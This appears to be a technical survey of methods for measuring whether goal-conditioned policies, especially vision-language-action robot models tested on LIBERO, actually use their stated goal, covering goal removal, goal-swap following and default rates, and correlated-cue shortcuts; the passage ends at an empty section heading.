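# Measuring how much a trained policy's behavior depends on its stated goal

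## What it means for a policy to depend on its stated goal

In machine learning, a policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from the current state of the world. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so that a single network can perform many tasks. It is usually written π(a|s,g), the probability of taking action a given state s and goal g. In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), the goal is itself a state that the agent should reach. In other work, it is a vector of numbers or an instruction in words. A policy's *stated goal* is the goal it receives as input, whatever its form.

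A policy given a stated goal can succeed without using it. If something in the scene usually indicates the goal, the network can learn to rely on that cue instead, and its scores will look the same as long as the cue and the stated goal agree. To measure how much the stated goal governs behavior, researchers may remove the goal or replace it with another, compute statistics over goals and actions, or examine or alter the network's activations. These methods do not all measure the same thing.

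### Agents and their goals

One test environment in *Hindsight Policy Gradients* (Rauber, Mutz and colleagues, 2017) is a grid of four rooms. Each episode gives the agent a target square, drawn uniformly at random, and the agent moves one square at a time. It receives a reward only when it reaches the target, and the reward is the number of time steps left plus one.

A robot arm may instead receive its goal as a sentence, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Its state consists of camera images and the positions of its joints. For a language-model agent, the stated goal is the task in its prompt, and the state is everything else in its context, including files, tool output, and its own earlier steps. Goal and state then arrive as text in one stream, so the experimenter partly decides where one ends and the other begins. If the prompt asks the agent to repair a date parser, and the only failing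 test in the repository concerns dates, the agent can get the same goal from either the prompt or the test.

We also need to define what counts as reaching a goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives each goal g a test f_g, which returns 1 if a state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The test may specify the whole state or only part of it, such as an object's horizontal position.

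There are three main ways to train a policy to reach goals. In imitation, training adjusts the network's parameters to raise log π(a|s,g) for the actions that a demonstrator took. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts for itself and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. It may almost never get that reward, and relabeling is one remedy. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. They therefore store each episode twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal that it actually reached. The third way uses relabeling for imitation. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, treat each action in an episode as a correct demonstration of how to reach any later state in that episode.

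All these methods score the action. None of them scores the route by which the network arrived at it.

### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

Much of the evidence on goal use comes from robots that take written instructions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to motor actions. Developers take a network pretrained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. They write the input as [I, ℓ, q], where I is the images, ℓ is the language instruction and q is the robot's joint state. The output is usually a chunk of several future actions. In π(a|s,g), I and q make up the state s, and ℓ is the stated goal g. The instruction could in principle also specify a manner of moving,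 but according to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), it serves mainly as goal conditioning in many VLAs.

LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, is where VLA developers most often report results. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study lifelong learning, the transfer of knowledge from one task to the next, and not to test whether robots use their instructions. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control. A program checks success with predicates such as In(bowl, drawer). Current work mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each:

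- **Spatial.** Every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one out by its location.
- **Object.** Every task is to pick up an object and put it in its place, with a different object each time.
- **Goal.** All ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement. Only what the robot should do with them differs.
- **Long.** These tasks take more steps and mix objects, layouts and goals.

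Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the suites differ in how much information the instruction adds to the image. In Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In Object, each target comes with its own set of distractor objects, so a policy can identify the task from the layout. In Spatial, the initial placement differs from task to task, so it also identifies the task.

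### Why success does not settle the matter

How well could a policy do if it ignored the goal altogether? Suppose that an episode allows only one outcome, and write p(g|s) for the probability of goal g given the starting state s. A goal-blind policy can do no better than bet on the likeliest goal in each state, which gives a success rate of

B = Σₛ p(s) · max_g p(g|s).

Success above B shows that the goal had some influence, but a policy that ignores its goal could score at or below B. LIBERO-Goal has ten equally common tasks in one scene, so B is 10%. The policy in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded 95.8% of the time on this suite with the instruction and 9.2% of the time, close to B, without it. In LIBERO-Object, the layout determines the task, so B is 100% and no score can show that the policy used its instruction.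 Some robot policies succeed there even when the instruction is missing or unreadable.

The condition of one outcome per episode matters because a grid agent that sweeps through every square will reach its target without knowing which square it is. Rauber and colleagues use a reward that shrinks with every step, so sweeping earns less reward than going straight to the target. Ghosh and colleagues rule out sweeping by counting only where the agent is when the episode ends.

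The formula implies that a lower score can be better evidence of goal use than a higher one. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports LIBERO results for a vision-language model that reasons at length before it acts, much like the language-model agent described above. The version trained only on LIBERO scored 97.0% on Object and 61.4% on Goal at a high effort setting. The 61.4% is far above 10%, so the instruction must have influenced what the robot did on Goal, but the 97.0% doesn't show whether it did on Object. 19% of the Goal episodes ended because the model had used up its context budget, so the shortfall on that suite doesn't mean that the model disregarded its instructions.

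Averages over all four suites hide this difference. Kadam and Parsa's survey lists recent LIBERO scores between 97.1% and 98.6%, and also cites evidence that many VLAs largely ignore the instruction. Both findings can hold because of how VLAs are trained. Their training data pairs each scene with an instruction and a demonstration, and when the scene is enough to predict the demonstration, the training loss does not favor a network that uses the instruction over one that ignores it. *LangForce* (2026) calls ignoring the instruction in this way a "vision shortcut". *LA4VLA* (2026) tests for the same behavior by holding the instruction fixed and changing the images to see whether the direction of movement changes with them.

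Even a policy that uses the instruction may use very little of it. Liu and colleagues trained a robot policy on LIBERO-Long with real instructions, encoded by a language model, and again with bare labels such as "Task 5". The success rate on new tasks, averaged over training, was 0.48 with the instructions and 0.50 with the labels, a difference well within the noise. They think the encoded sentences served only to tell the tasks apart. Such a policy depends on its stated goal only to select among tasks it knows. Exchanging one known instruction for another should change its behavior accordingly, but a new combination of familiar words may do nothing useful.

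### Encoding, sensitivity and tracking

"The policy uses its goal" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

The weakest claim is that the network *encodes* the goal, meaning that someone could work out from its activations which goal it received. This is trivially true near the input of any goal-conditioned network, since the goal is one of the inputs. The claim is informative only for deeper layers, and even a deep layer may encode the goal without that information affecting the output.

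*Goal sensitivity* means that a policy's actions change, in any direction, when its stated goal changes. Formally, there is a pair of goals g and g′ for which π(a|s,g) and π(a|s,g′) differ at the same state s. Most of this literature assumes, and Rauber and colleagues state explicitly, that the goal does not affect what happens next once the state and action are given. Under this assumption, if changing the goal leads to systematically different results from the same state, the policy must have chosen its actions differently.

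*Goal tracking* also requires that when the stated goal changes from g to g′, the policy's behavior changes to pursue g′, that is, to bring about a state that satisfies f_g′. A robot that hesitates or drops the bowl when it receives an unusual instruction is goal-sensitive, but it tracks the goal only if it turns to the newly named object.

Where two goals call for different actions, tracking implies sensitivity, and sensitivity implies encoding, because the goal cannot change the output without first changing the layers in between. Neither implication holds in reverse. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, document a case of encoding and sensitivity with hardly any tracking. In the two VLAs they probed, they could read the instructed object from the activations almost perfectly, and changing the instruction changed the action predictions inside the network. Yet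 the robots mostly went for the object associated with the scene in training. An experimenter who examined only the activations would have correctly reported that the policies encode their goal, but might have wrongly expected them to usually pursue it.

### The fork and the lamp

A small artificial example lets us check each measure against a known answer. A corridor forks left and right. The stated goal is "left" in half of the episodes and "right" in the other half, and the agent succeeds if it takes the stated branch. A lamp hangs over each branch, and only one is lit. The lit lamp is over the stated branch in 95% of training episodes and over the other branch in the remaining 5%. Out of 1,000 training episodes, 475 have the goal and the lit lamp both on the left, 475 have both on the right, and 50 have them on opposite sides.

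The lamp is a *correlated cue*, which is a feature of the state or scene that predicted the goal in training and that a policy can use in place of the goal. The best goal-blind success rate B is 95% with the lamp in view and would be 50% without it.

Four policies serve as test cases. The last two columns of the table show what a good measure should report at the fork when the goal changes and the lamp stays fixed.

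| Policy | Behavior | Training success | Goal sensitivity | Goal tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Goes to the stated side | 100% | Full | Full |
| Lamp-follower | Goes to the lit side | 95% | None | None |
| Opposite policy | Goes to the side not stated | 0% | Full | None |
| Familiar-only follower | Obeys the goal in rooms like those of training, always turns left elsewhere | 100% | Full in familiar rooms, none elsewhere | Full in familiar rooms, none elsewhere |

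Even a policy that always follows its goal can show no sensitivity to it in some states. In the corridor before the fork, both goals require walking straight ahead, so the policy acts the same way under either. Zero sensitivity is therefore evidence that a policy ignores its goal only in states where the goals require different actions.

The table has no column for encoding because the four rules specify each policy's behavior but not how its network produces it. The follower and the opposite policy must encode the goal, since their outputs depend on it. The lamp-follower may also encode the goal without using it, in which case a probe that detects the goal is correct.

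The lamp-follower is hard to tell from the follower by success rate alone. It fails only when the lamp and the goal conflict, and a test of 20 episodes drawn from the training distribution has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of containing no conflict. With 50 trials, the usual number per LIBERO task, the chance is still about 8%. The lamp-follower's actions also agree with the stated goal 95% of the time, so any measure that compares goals with actions without holding the lamp fixed will wrongly indicate that its behavior depends on the goal. In a building where the lamps light at random, it walks to the lit side as competently as before, but its success rate drops to 50%. This pattern is known as goal misgeneralization.

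Relabeling can entrench the habit of following the lamp. If an agent always goes to the lit side and training relabels each episode with the side it reached, lamp and goal agree in every relabeled episode, and the informative 5% in which they conflicted are lost. Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep the original goals in the data, so their method retains these conflicts. A method that trains only on relabeled goals, like that of Ghosh and colleagues, would have conflicts to learn from only when the agent happened to turn into the dark branch.

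A cue that correlates with the task is a reason to measure reliance, but it does not show that the policy relies on the cue. Xie and Alanwar built something close to the lamp example with a real VLA. They painted a colored square, one color per task, into every training image of LIBERO-Goal, so that the picture alone identified the task. They then tested the policy with an instruction for one task and the square for another. It carried out the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy that had never seen the squares. They attribute this to the pretrained network, which could already make good use of the instruction and so had little to gain from learning the square.

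The opposite policy has a success rate of zero, so no sensible training would keep it, though a sign error in the goal's coordinates could produce one. It is useful for checking measures of dependence. The stated goal completely determines its action, so a measure that ignores direction will give it the same score as the follower.

In an unfamiliar room, the familiar-only follower succeeds 100% of the time when the goal is left and 0% when it is right. Its overall success rate of 50% could be mistaken for partial obedience. In familiar rooms, it acts exactly like the follower for every goal, whichever lamp is lit, so behavioral tests in those rooms alone cannot distinguish the two.

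## Removing or replacing the stated goal

The most direct way to test whether a policy depends on its stated goal is to change the goal and see whether the policy's behavior changes. An experimenter can remove the goal (*goal removal*) or replace it with another achievable one (a *goal swap*). Removal is easier to run because it needs no second task, but it gives weaker evidence because there is no new goal for the policy's behavior to track.

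### Two ways to take the goal away

Goal removal can refer to two experiments. In the first, the experimenter runs a trained policy with its goal input blanked, dropped or replaced by noise, and the score measures how well that policy performs without its goal. In the second, the experimenter trains another policy that never receives a goal. Its score estimates the goal-blind success rate B, which is a property of the task and doesn't show how the first policy works.

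Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran the first experiment on three VLAs, using the weights their developers released for LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and π0 has 3 billion. π0.5 succeeded π0 and was pretrained on a wider mix of data. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
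| OpenVLA-OFT | Images and instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Images and instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Images only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Images and instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Images only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 keep more than half of their success without any instruction. On the Goal suite, however, both score almost exactly B, which is 10%, and π0 scores below it, averaging 3.4% per task. Without an instruction, π0's behavior cannot depend on which of the ten tasks the experimenter is scoring, so this average means that it completed one of the ten in about 34% of episodes and none in the rest.

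*LangForce* reports the second experiment, in which a network received no instructions during training or testing. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, this network succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture with instructions. On LIBERO, the network without instructions scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, each within eight points of the network with instructions. On Goal, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the network with instructions.

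The two experiments can give very different numbers for the same suite. On LIBERO-Object, a policy trained without instructions scores 99.6%, so the image contains all the information the task requires. Yet π0 loses 72 points there when the instruction is removed at test time, a drop that missing information cannot explain. Either π0 relied on the instruction to choose the object, although it didn't need to, or a missing instruction is so unlike its training inputs that it disrupts the whole policy. Blanking the instruction does not show which explanation is correct.

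A policy trained without goals estimates B only for scenes like those in its training data. In a third *LangForce* experiment, the network was trained without instructions on two large collections of real-robot demonstrations and reached an action-prediction loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions. *LangForce* calls these losses comparable, though the first is over 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images, the network without instructions almost never succeeded, while the baseline with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time. The instruction therefore mattered far more in the new scenes than the training losses suggested. However, the network without instructions may have failed because it could not infer the task from unfamiliar images, so its near-zero score does not show that those scenes allow more than one task.

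### What a blank goal does to a policy

There are many ways to blank a goal, and the choice can change the result. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several VLAs an empty instruction string. The table lists their scores beside those of Fang and colleagues, who describe their method as dropping the language input.

| Policy and suite | Language dropped (%) | Empty string (%) |
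|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 83.2 | 58.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.2 | 96.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 68.2 | 55.0 |
| π0.5, Object | 56.6 | 31.6 |
| π0.5, Goal | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| π0.5, Long | 71.6 | 56.6 |

Goal ranks last in both columns, so the ordering of the suites partly survives a change of method, but the sizes of the drops differ. On Object, π0.5 keeps over half of its success in the first column and loses about two thirds in the second. The blank may not be the only cause of this gap. In the π0.5 runs by Grant and colleagues, every episode of a task began from one fixed layout, and the scores with normal instructions were also somewhat lower, at 91.0% on Spatial against 98.8%.

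Dependence on the instruction can vary between checkpoints of the same architecture. SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, succeeded on LIBERO-Object in 89.2% of episodes with the correct instruction and in none of 500 with an empty one. One-token and irrelevant prompts also gave zero successes, in 12 episodes each. Another SmolVLA checkpoint, fine-tuned for the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded on 82.0% of easy-task episodes without an instruction, against 85.0% with one. The LIBERO checkpoint needs some familiar sentence to succeed, but these tests don't show whether it would follow a different familiar sentence.

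If the goal is a pair of coordinates, filling the input with zeros sets the goal to the origin, which may be a valid target, instead of removing it. Filling it with noise can similarly specify a random goal. A language-model agent may infer a deleted task from the rest of its context, as with the date parser.

Omitting the instruction at random during training can make a blank instruction familiar to the network, but it also rewards the network for managing without the instruction. Image generators often use this technique so that a single network can run with or without a prompt. When Fang and colleagues tried it on π0.5, it weakened the policy's dependence on the instruction, which they wanted to measure. Asked for a new object in a familiar scene, the robot touched that object in 9.5% of episodes, against 39.3% for the ordinary model, even though they also used the network's output without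 language to amplify the instruction's effect.

The fork policies show why removing the goal, even with a perfect blank, cannot settle how much a policy depends on it. Their rules do not specify what to do without a goal. Suppose two followers both obey every stated goal, but without one, the first turns at random and the second follows the lamp. In rooms like the training rooms, blanking the goal lowers the first follower's success rate to 50% and the second's only to 95%. The lamp-follower, which never uses its goal, also scores 95%. The opposite policy, if it turns at random without a goal, rises from 0% to 50%. A high score without the goal shows that the policy can succeed without it, but not what the policy does when the goal is present and disagrees with the scene.

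### The goal-swap test

A goal swap creates that disagreement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an alternative goal g′ that the agent could achieve from the same starting state, and that requires different actions from the original goal g.
2. Reset the environment to the same starting state and change only the stated goal.
3. Run the whole episode. Later states will differ, but only because the policy acted differently or the simulation involves chance.
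4. Class the outcome as pursuit of g′, pursuit of the goal that went with the scene in training, or neither.

The *following rate* F is the share of trials that pursue the new goal. The *default rate* D is the share that pursue the goal associated with the scene in training. If every trial falls into exactly one class, the remaining share is 1 − F − D, which includes trials in which the robot freezes, drops something or goes for a third object. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill, and checking for this requires separate controls. Experimenters can also change the goal partway through an episode, as Grant and colleagues did in one condition.

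F needs a baseline, since a policy may sometimes pursue g′ when nobody has asked for it. Running the original goal in the same states supplies one:

T = P(pursues g′ | stated goal g′) − P(pursues g′ | stated goal g).

A policy that ignores its goal has T = 0, however often it happens to reach g′.

For example, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups, then tested it on a real robot. When the instruction named the left cup, the arm went for it in 2 of 10 trials and for the middle cup in the other 8, so F is 20% and D is 80%. When the instruction named the middle cup, the arm never went for the left one, so T is also 20 percentage points. With only ten trials, a 95% interval for F runs from about 6% to 51%.

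In another scene, the trained object was a roll of tape. When asked for the mustard bottle, the robot went for the mustard in 6 trials, the tape in 3 and a tube of Pringles in 1, which gives an F of 60%, a D of 30% and 10% neither. When asked for the Pringles, it went for the Pringles in 8 trials and the mustard in 2. Those 2 errors are not defaults, because the mustard was not the trained object, so counting every wrong object as a default would overstate D.

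The alternative goal must be achievable. For *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) built 59 new tasks on unchanged LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp each object and reach the destination, and that the program could detect success. By contrast, Grant and colleagues instructed π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes. The word "not" therefore had little effect, but this instruction is a poor goal swap because it names no other outcome to pursue, and a manipulation dataset is unlikely to contain demonstrations of standing still.

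On their new tasks, Hou and Zhao found that the success of π0.5 fell from 93.8% to 21.4%. The result depended on which part of the instruction they changed:

| Change to the instruction | Tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A different object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
| A different destination | 13 | 0.0 |
| A different location for identifying the object | 5 | 11.0 |
| Opening a drawer instead | 3 | 31.7 |

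The zero means that the policy succeeded in none of 260 episodes, with the same bowl in the gripper and only the destination changed. Hou and Zhao conclude that the policy never redirects to a new destination. But they measured success, and an episode counts as a failure whether the robot puts the bowl in its old place or drops it on the way to the new one. Their data therefore give a lower bound on the following rate but don't determine the default rate. In an earlier experiment of this kind, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) recorded what the robots did after the target object was changed, and in nearly all episodes they carried out the original task.

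The LangGap experiments also show why a swap must run in both directions. Fine-tuning π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of a single new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorization. After such training, the policy may perform the new task by default in that scene, whatever the instruction. Restoring the old instruction and checking whether the robot returns to the old task would test this. Testing many tasks in one scene also helps avoid mistaking a default for instruction following, because B is only 1/k when k tasks are equally common.

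### LIBERO-CF

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark in Fang and colleagues' paper, records both halves of a swap. It gives LIBERO scenes new but feasible instructions, with 50 trials per task, in four suites:

- **CF-Spatial** has 15 tasks whose targets were background objects in the original scenes.
- **CF-Object** has 10 tasks that name different objects from the original instructions.
- **CF-Long** has 10 longer tasks with new targets.
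- **CF-OOD** has 15 tasks with objects that never appeared in fine-tuning.

The benchmark has two metrics. *Grounding* means the gripper touches the target object, whether or not the robot completes the task. *Success* means the robot completes the task. For each metric, the benchmark reports a "faithful" rate for the task in the new instruction, which corresponds to the following rate, and a "biased" rate for the original training task, which corresponds to the default rate. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites. It includes X-VLA, a model with 0.9 billion parameters that Fang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

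| Policy | Grounding, faithful | Grounding, biased | Success, faithful | Success, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

All four policies perform the old task far more often than the new one. Their high biased success rates rule out general confusion as the main explanation. OpenVLA-OFT still completes the trained task in 78.6% of episodes when given a new instruction, so it can act competently despite the unfamiliar sentence. Jiang and colleagues replaced target objects in a similar test and also took measurements inside the network.

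Following rates vary so much between test suites that no single average describes any of these models. π0 touches the named object in 70.9% of episodes on CF-Spatial but in 6.0% on CF-Object. X-VLA completes the new task in 47.6% of episodes on CF-Long and in none on CF-Object.

The classes can also overlap for grounding. On CF-Spatial, π0's two grounding rates are 70.9% and 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so the gripper must have touched both objects in at least 8% of episodes. To keep F and D from overlapping, an experimenter could class each episode by the object the gripper touches first.

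These results also show that removing the instruction and swapping it can give very different pictures of how much a policy depends on language. Without an instruction, π0 kept 18.5% success on LIBERO and π0.5 kept 51.7%, so π0 appears much more dependent on language. After a swap, however, their average faithful grounding rates were almost equal, at 28.8% and 30.8%, and π0.5 completed slightly more of the new tasks. Much of π0's drop after removing the instruction evidently did not come from an ability to follow whatever the instruction names.

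To see what was drawing the robots away, Fang and colleagues then made a version of CF-Spatial called CF-Focused, which removed the object used in the training task and kept the new instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. Grounding rose from 6.8% to 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 70.9% to 92.7% for π0, and from 39.3% to 68.5% for π0.5. Many of the earlier failures therefore depended on the presence of the trained object. Part of the gain may come from having fewer wrong objects in the scene, which would also help a policy that reached for objects at random.

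A second intervention suggests that the instruction does push these policies in the right direction, but too weakly. Fang and colleagues computed the action with the instruction, a_with, and without it, a_without, and then exaggerated the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained network supplying a_without, π0.5's faithful grounding rose from 30.8% to 46.3% and its biased grounding fell from 65.6% to 52.2%. If the instruction had only disturbed the actions at random, enlarging its effect should not have brought the gripper to the named object more often.

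The default can be a whole sequence of actions. In one real-robot scene, the trained task was to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction reversed the order, the robot often still began with the apple. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot frequently added the banana too. A scorer who checked only whether the apple reached the tray would have counted these last episodes as successes.

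### Wording, difficulty and chance

Replacing the stated goal changes the instruction's wording as well as its meaning, and VLAs react to wording. A change in success after a goal swap therefore doesn't by itself prove that the policy responded to the new goal. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) defines a test for sensitivity to wording, which compares success rates over a fixed set of layouts when the same goal is phrased in different ways. A "single-edit swing" is a pair of these phrasings that differ by one edit and have significantly different success rates. The paper charts such swings for both π0 and π0.5.

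Experimenters can test whether replacing the goal changes behavior more than paraphrasing it does. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured a gap of 0.4361 between the actions produced by equivalent instructions. Removing 32 feature directions estimated to carry wording reduced the gap to 0.2282, while removing 32 random directions left it at 0.4386, so the wording directions accounted for about half of the gap. Because paraphrasing alone can produce a gap of 0.4361, a gap of that size after a goal swap would not show that the policy had responded to the new goal rather than the new wording.

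A goal given as coordinates cannot be paraphrased, but it can be replaced with a different goal that calls for the same first move. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents in a maze, replacing the final goal with either the midpoint of a shortest route to it or an off-route point at the same distance from the start. The agents' actions mostly stayed the same when the new goal was the midpoint, but changed when it was an off-route point that required a different movement. The cosine similarity between the old and new actions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, was 0.789 for midpoints and −0.072 for off-route points.

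Replacement tests should also control for difficulty. If the new object is harder to grasp than the old one, success will fall even for a policy that always follows its goal. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a camera's next movement from features of the current view and of a goal image. Replacing the goal image with one of similar difficulty from another scene turned the predicted movement by 30° to 46°. But the correct goal did not reliably produce better predictions than the wrong one. It changed the share of predictions that made progress by between −2.3 and +1.2 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero. The predictions were therefore sensitive to the goal but did not measurably track it. The experiment scored single predictions against recorded trajectories, so it provides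 little evidence about how an agent would perform over a whole episode.

Finally, the same policy with the same goal can behave differently from run to run. For a success rate p over n independent episodes, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 74% over 100 episodes, it is 4.4 percentage points, and the difference between two independent runs of this size has a standard error of about 6 points. Repeating the original condition estimates this variation directly, and using the same starting states under both goals reduces it.

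### Policies that respond to a changed goal

The swap test can distinguish between policies because some pass it. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 follows the new goal almost as well as the old one. Each scene holds six objects of different categories, all of which the robot could pick up, and only the instruction identifies the target. In 100 fixed scenes, the arm reached the original target in 74% of episodes. When the instruction named another visible object, the arm reached that object in 72%. This two-point difference is within the variation between repeated evaluations on the benchmark, which was up to five points.

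The two rates are also evidence against a goal-blind policy, which would behave the same way under both instructions. If such a policy reached one object per episode, its rates for the two objects could add up to at most 100%, whereas the observed rates add up to 146%. The arm may pass near several objects in one episode, so the sum can exceed 100%, but a goal-blind policy would have to do this very often to reach 146%.

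Differences in training data may explain why π0.5 follows its instruction here but mostly fails to in LIBERO-CF. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on scenes with many feasible alternatives, in which the target objects appeared about equally often. A network that ignored the instruction would have fitted those demonstrations badly, though it would have fitted the ones in most LIBERO suites well. The robots and metrics also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, Fang and colleagues found that small amounts of data can matter. With no demonstrations of the alternative tasks, their π0.5 robot put a cup on a plate in 3 of 10 trials and in a basket in none. With two demonstrations of each task, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on each.

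Zhao and colleagues also tried instructions that had no valid target: an empty string, the word "object", and the name of something absent from the scene. The arm reached some object in 99% to 100% of these episodes and lifted one in 64% to 66%. The instruction determines which object the robot reaches for but hardly affects whether it grasps one. A test that counted any successful grasp as following the instruction would have missed that the robot's choice of object tracked the instruction in the first experiment, and that the robot kept grasping without a valid target in this one.

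The clearest dependence on a goal input comes from the agents that Swaminathan and colleagues trained. Their policy does not receive the goal's coordinates. An encoder ψ maps positions into a learned space, and the policy receives the direction and distance from the current position x to the goal g in that space:

v = ψ(g) − ψ(x), r = ‖v‖, d = v/r.

The policy receives the full physical state along with a goal direction d and a distance r. In a U-shaped maze, the experimenters replaced d with −d and left the state, the encoder and r unchanged. They tested three trained policies on 42 pairs of start and goal positions with four initial headings each, for a total of 504 episodes per condition. Success fell from 45.8% to 0.2% (one episode). Replacing d with the direction of another goal, a direction at right angles to the correct one or a zero vector also reduced success substantially.

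In a second task, the agent had to push a puck to a target, and reversing the input direction reduced success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The agent still touched the puck frequently but could no longer send it the right way, so the reversed input had not simply broken the policy.

This is strong evidence that the policy is sensitive to its goal, and its success with correct directions shows that the goal's influence is useful. The experiment does not fully test whether the policy tracks the goal it is given, because success here means reaching the original goal, and a reversed direction in a learned space may not point to any reachable place. Measuring a following rate would require giving the policy the direction to another goal in the maze and counting how often it arrives there.

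### Fixing the goal and changing the scene

The reverse test holds the stated goal fixed and changes the scene, which directly measures how strongly the scene affects the action. The results can be hard to interpret because a good policy should usually respond to the scene. If the bowl moves, for example, the arm must move differently to follow the same instruction. The test gives a clear answer only when the instruction alone determines what should happen.

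*LA4VLA* therefore used short commands that specify a direction, such as lowering an object or moving it left. The policy had been trained in the standard way, on paired images and instructions. The experiment varied the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's joint state fixed, and measured how often the predicted movement ended on the commanded side of its starting point. Chance is 50%, and each condition had 100 cases.

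| Image | Movement on the commanded side (%) |
|---|---|
| The one that went with the instruction | 98 |
| None | 63 |
| Another from the same scene, not paired with the instruction | 66 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35 |

The policy seems to follow its usual image almost perfectly. With an image from the opposite movement, it goes the wrong way in 65% of cases, about three standard errors from chance. If the swap had only disrupted the policy, the rate would have been near 50%, so the image must have been steering the movement. The condition without an image is harder to interpret, as with a blank instruction, because it may show that the policy relies on the image or only what happens when an input that was always present is removed.

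In robot manipulation, it is often easier to change the cue in the scene and leave the target in place. CF-Focused does this by removing the trained object. Xie and Alanwar did it more cleanly by painting colored squares into LIBERO images, since a square does not affect how the robot should move.

### Both tests at the fork

At the fork, an experimenter can set the stated goal and the lamp independently. Suppose the swap test changes the stated goal from the lit side to the dark side, which makes the lit side the default. The reverse test keeps the goal fixed and moves the light to the other branch. Rates are in percent, T is in percentage points, and the results average over rooms with the left lamp lit and rooms with the right lamp lit.

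| Policy | F | D | T | Turns the other way when the light moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Lamp-follower | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Opposite policy | 0 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Familiar-only follower, familiar room | 100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Familiar-only follower, unfamiliar room | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The lamp-follower and the opposite policy have the same following and default rates. When the goal changes to the dark side, both go to the lit side, the lamp-follower because it is lit and the opposite policy because it is not the stated side. An experimenter who ran only the swapped goal would conclude that both ignore their goal and follow the lamp. T distinguishes them, because under the original goal the opposite policy always went to the dark side and the lamp-follower never did. The reverse test also distinguishes them, but on its own it does not distinguish the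 opposite policy from the follower, since neither reacts to the light.

The familiar-only follower always turns left in an unfamiliar room, so its F of 50% there is the average of 100% for one goal and 0% for the other. Reporting F separately for each goal shows this, and so does T, because the policy turns left as often under the original goal as under the new one. Hou and Zhao's average of 29.3% for a changed object also combines tasks with success rates from 0% to 80%. An average like this could arise because the robot partly follows the new instruction in every task, or because a few new instructions happen to match what it would have done anyway.

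## Separating inability from failure to follow the goal

A robot that fails after a goal swap may have ignored the new goal or pursued it without the skill to finish. Both count as failures in a success rate. Experimenters can separate the two by scoring the attempt as well as the outcome, checking that the policy can reach each goal when nothing competes with it, or comparing its performance with what its measured abilities would allow.

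### Scoring the attempt

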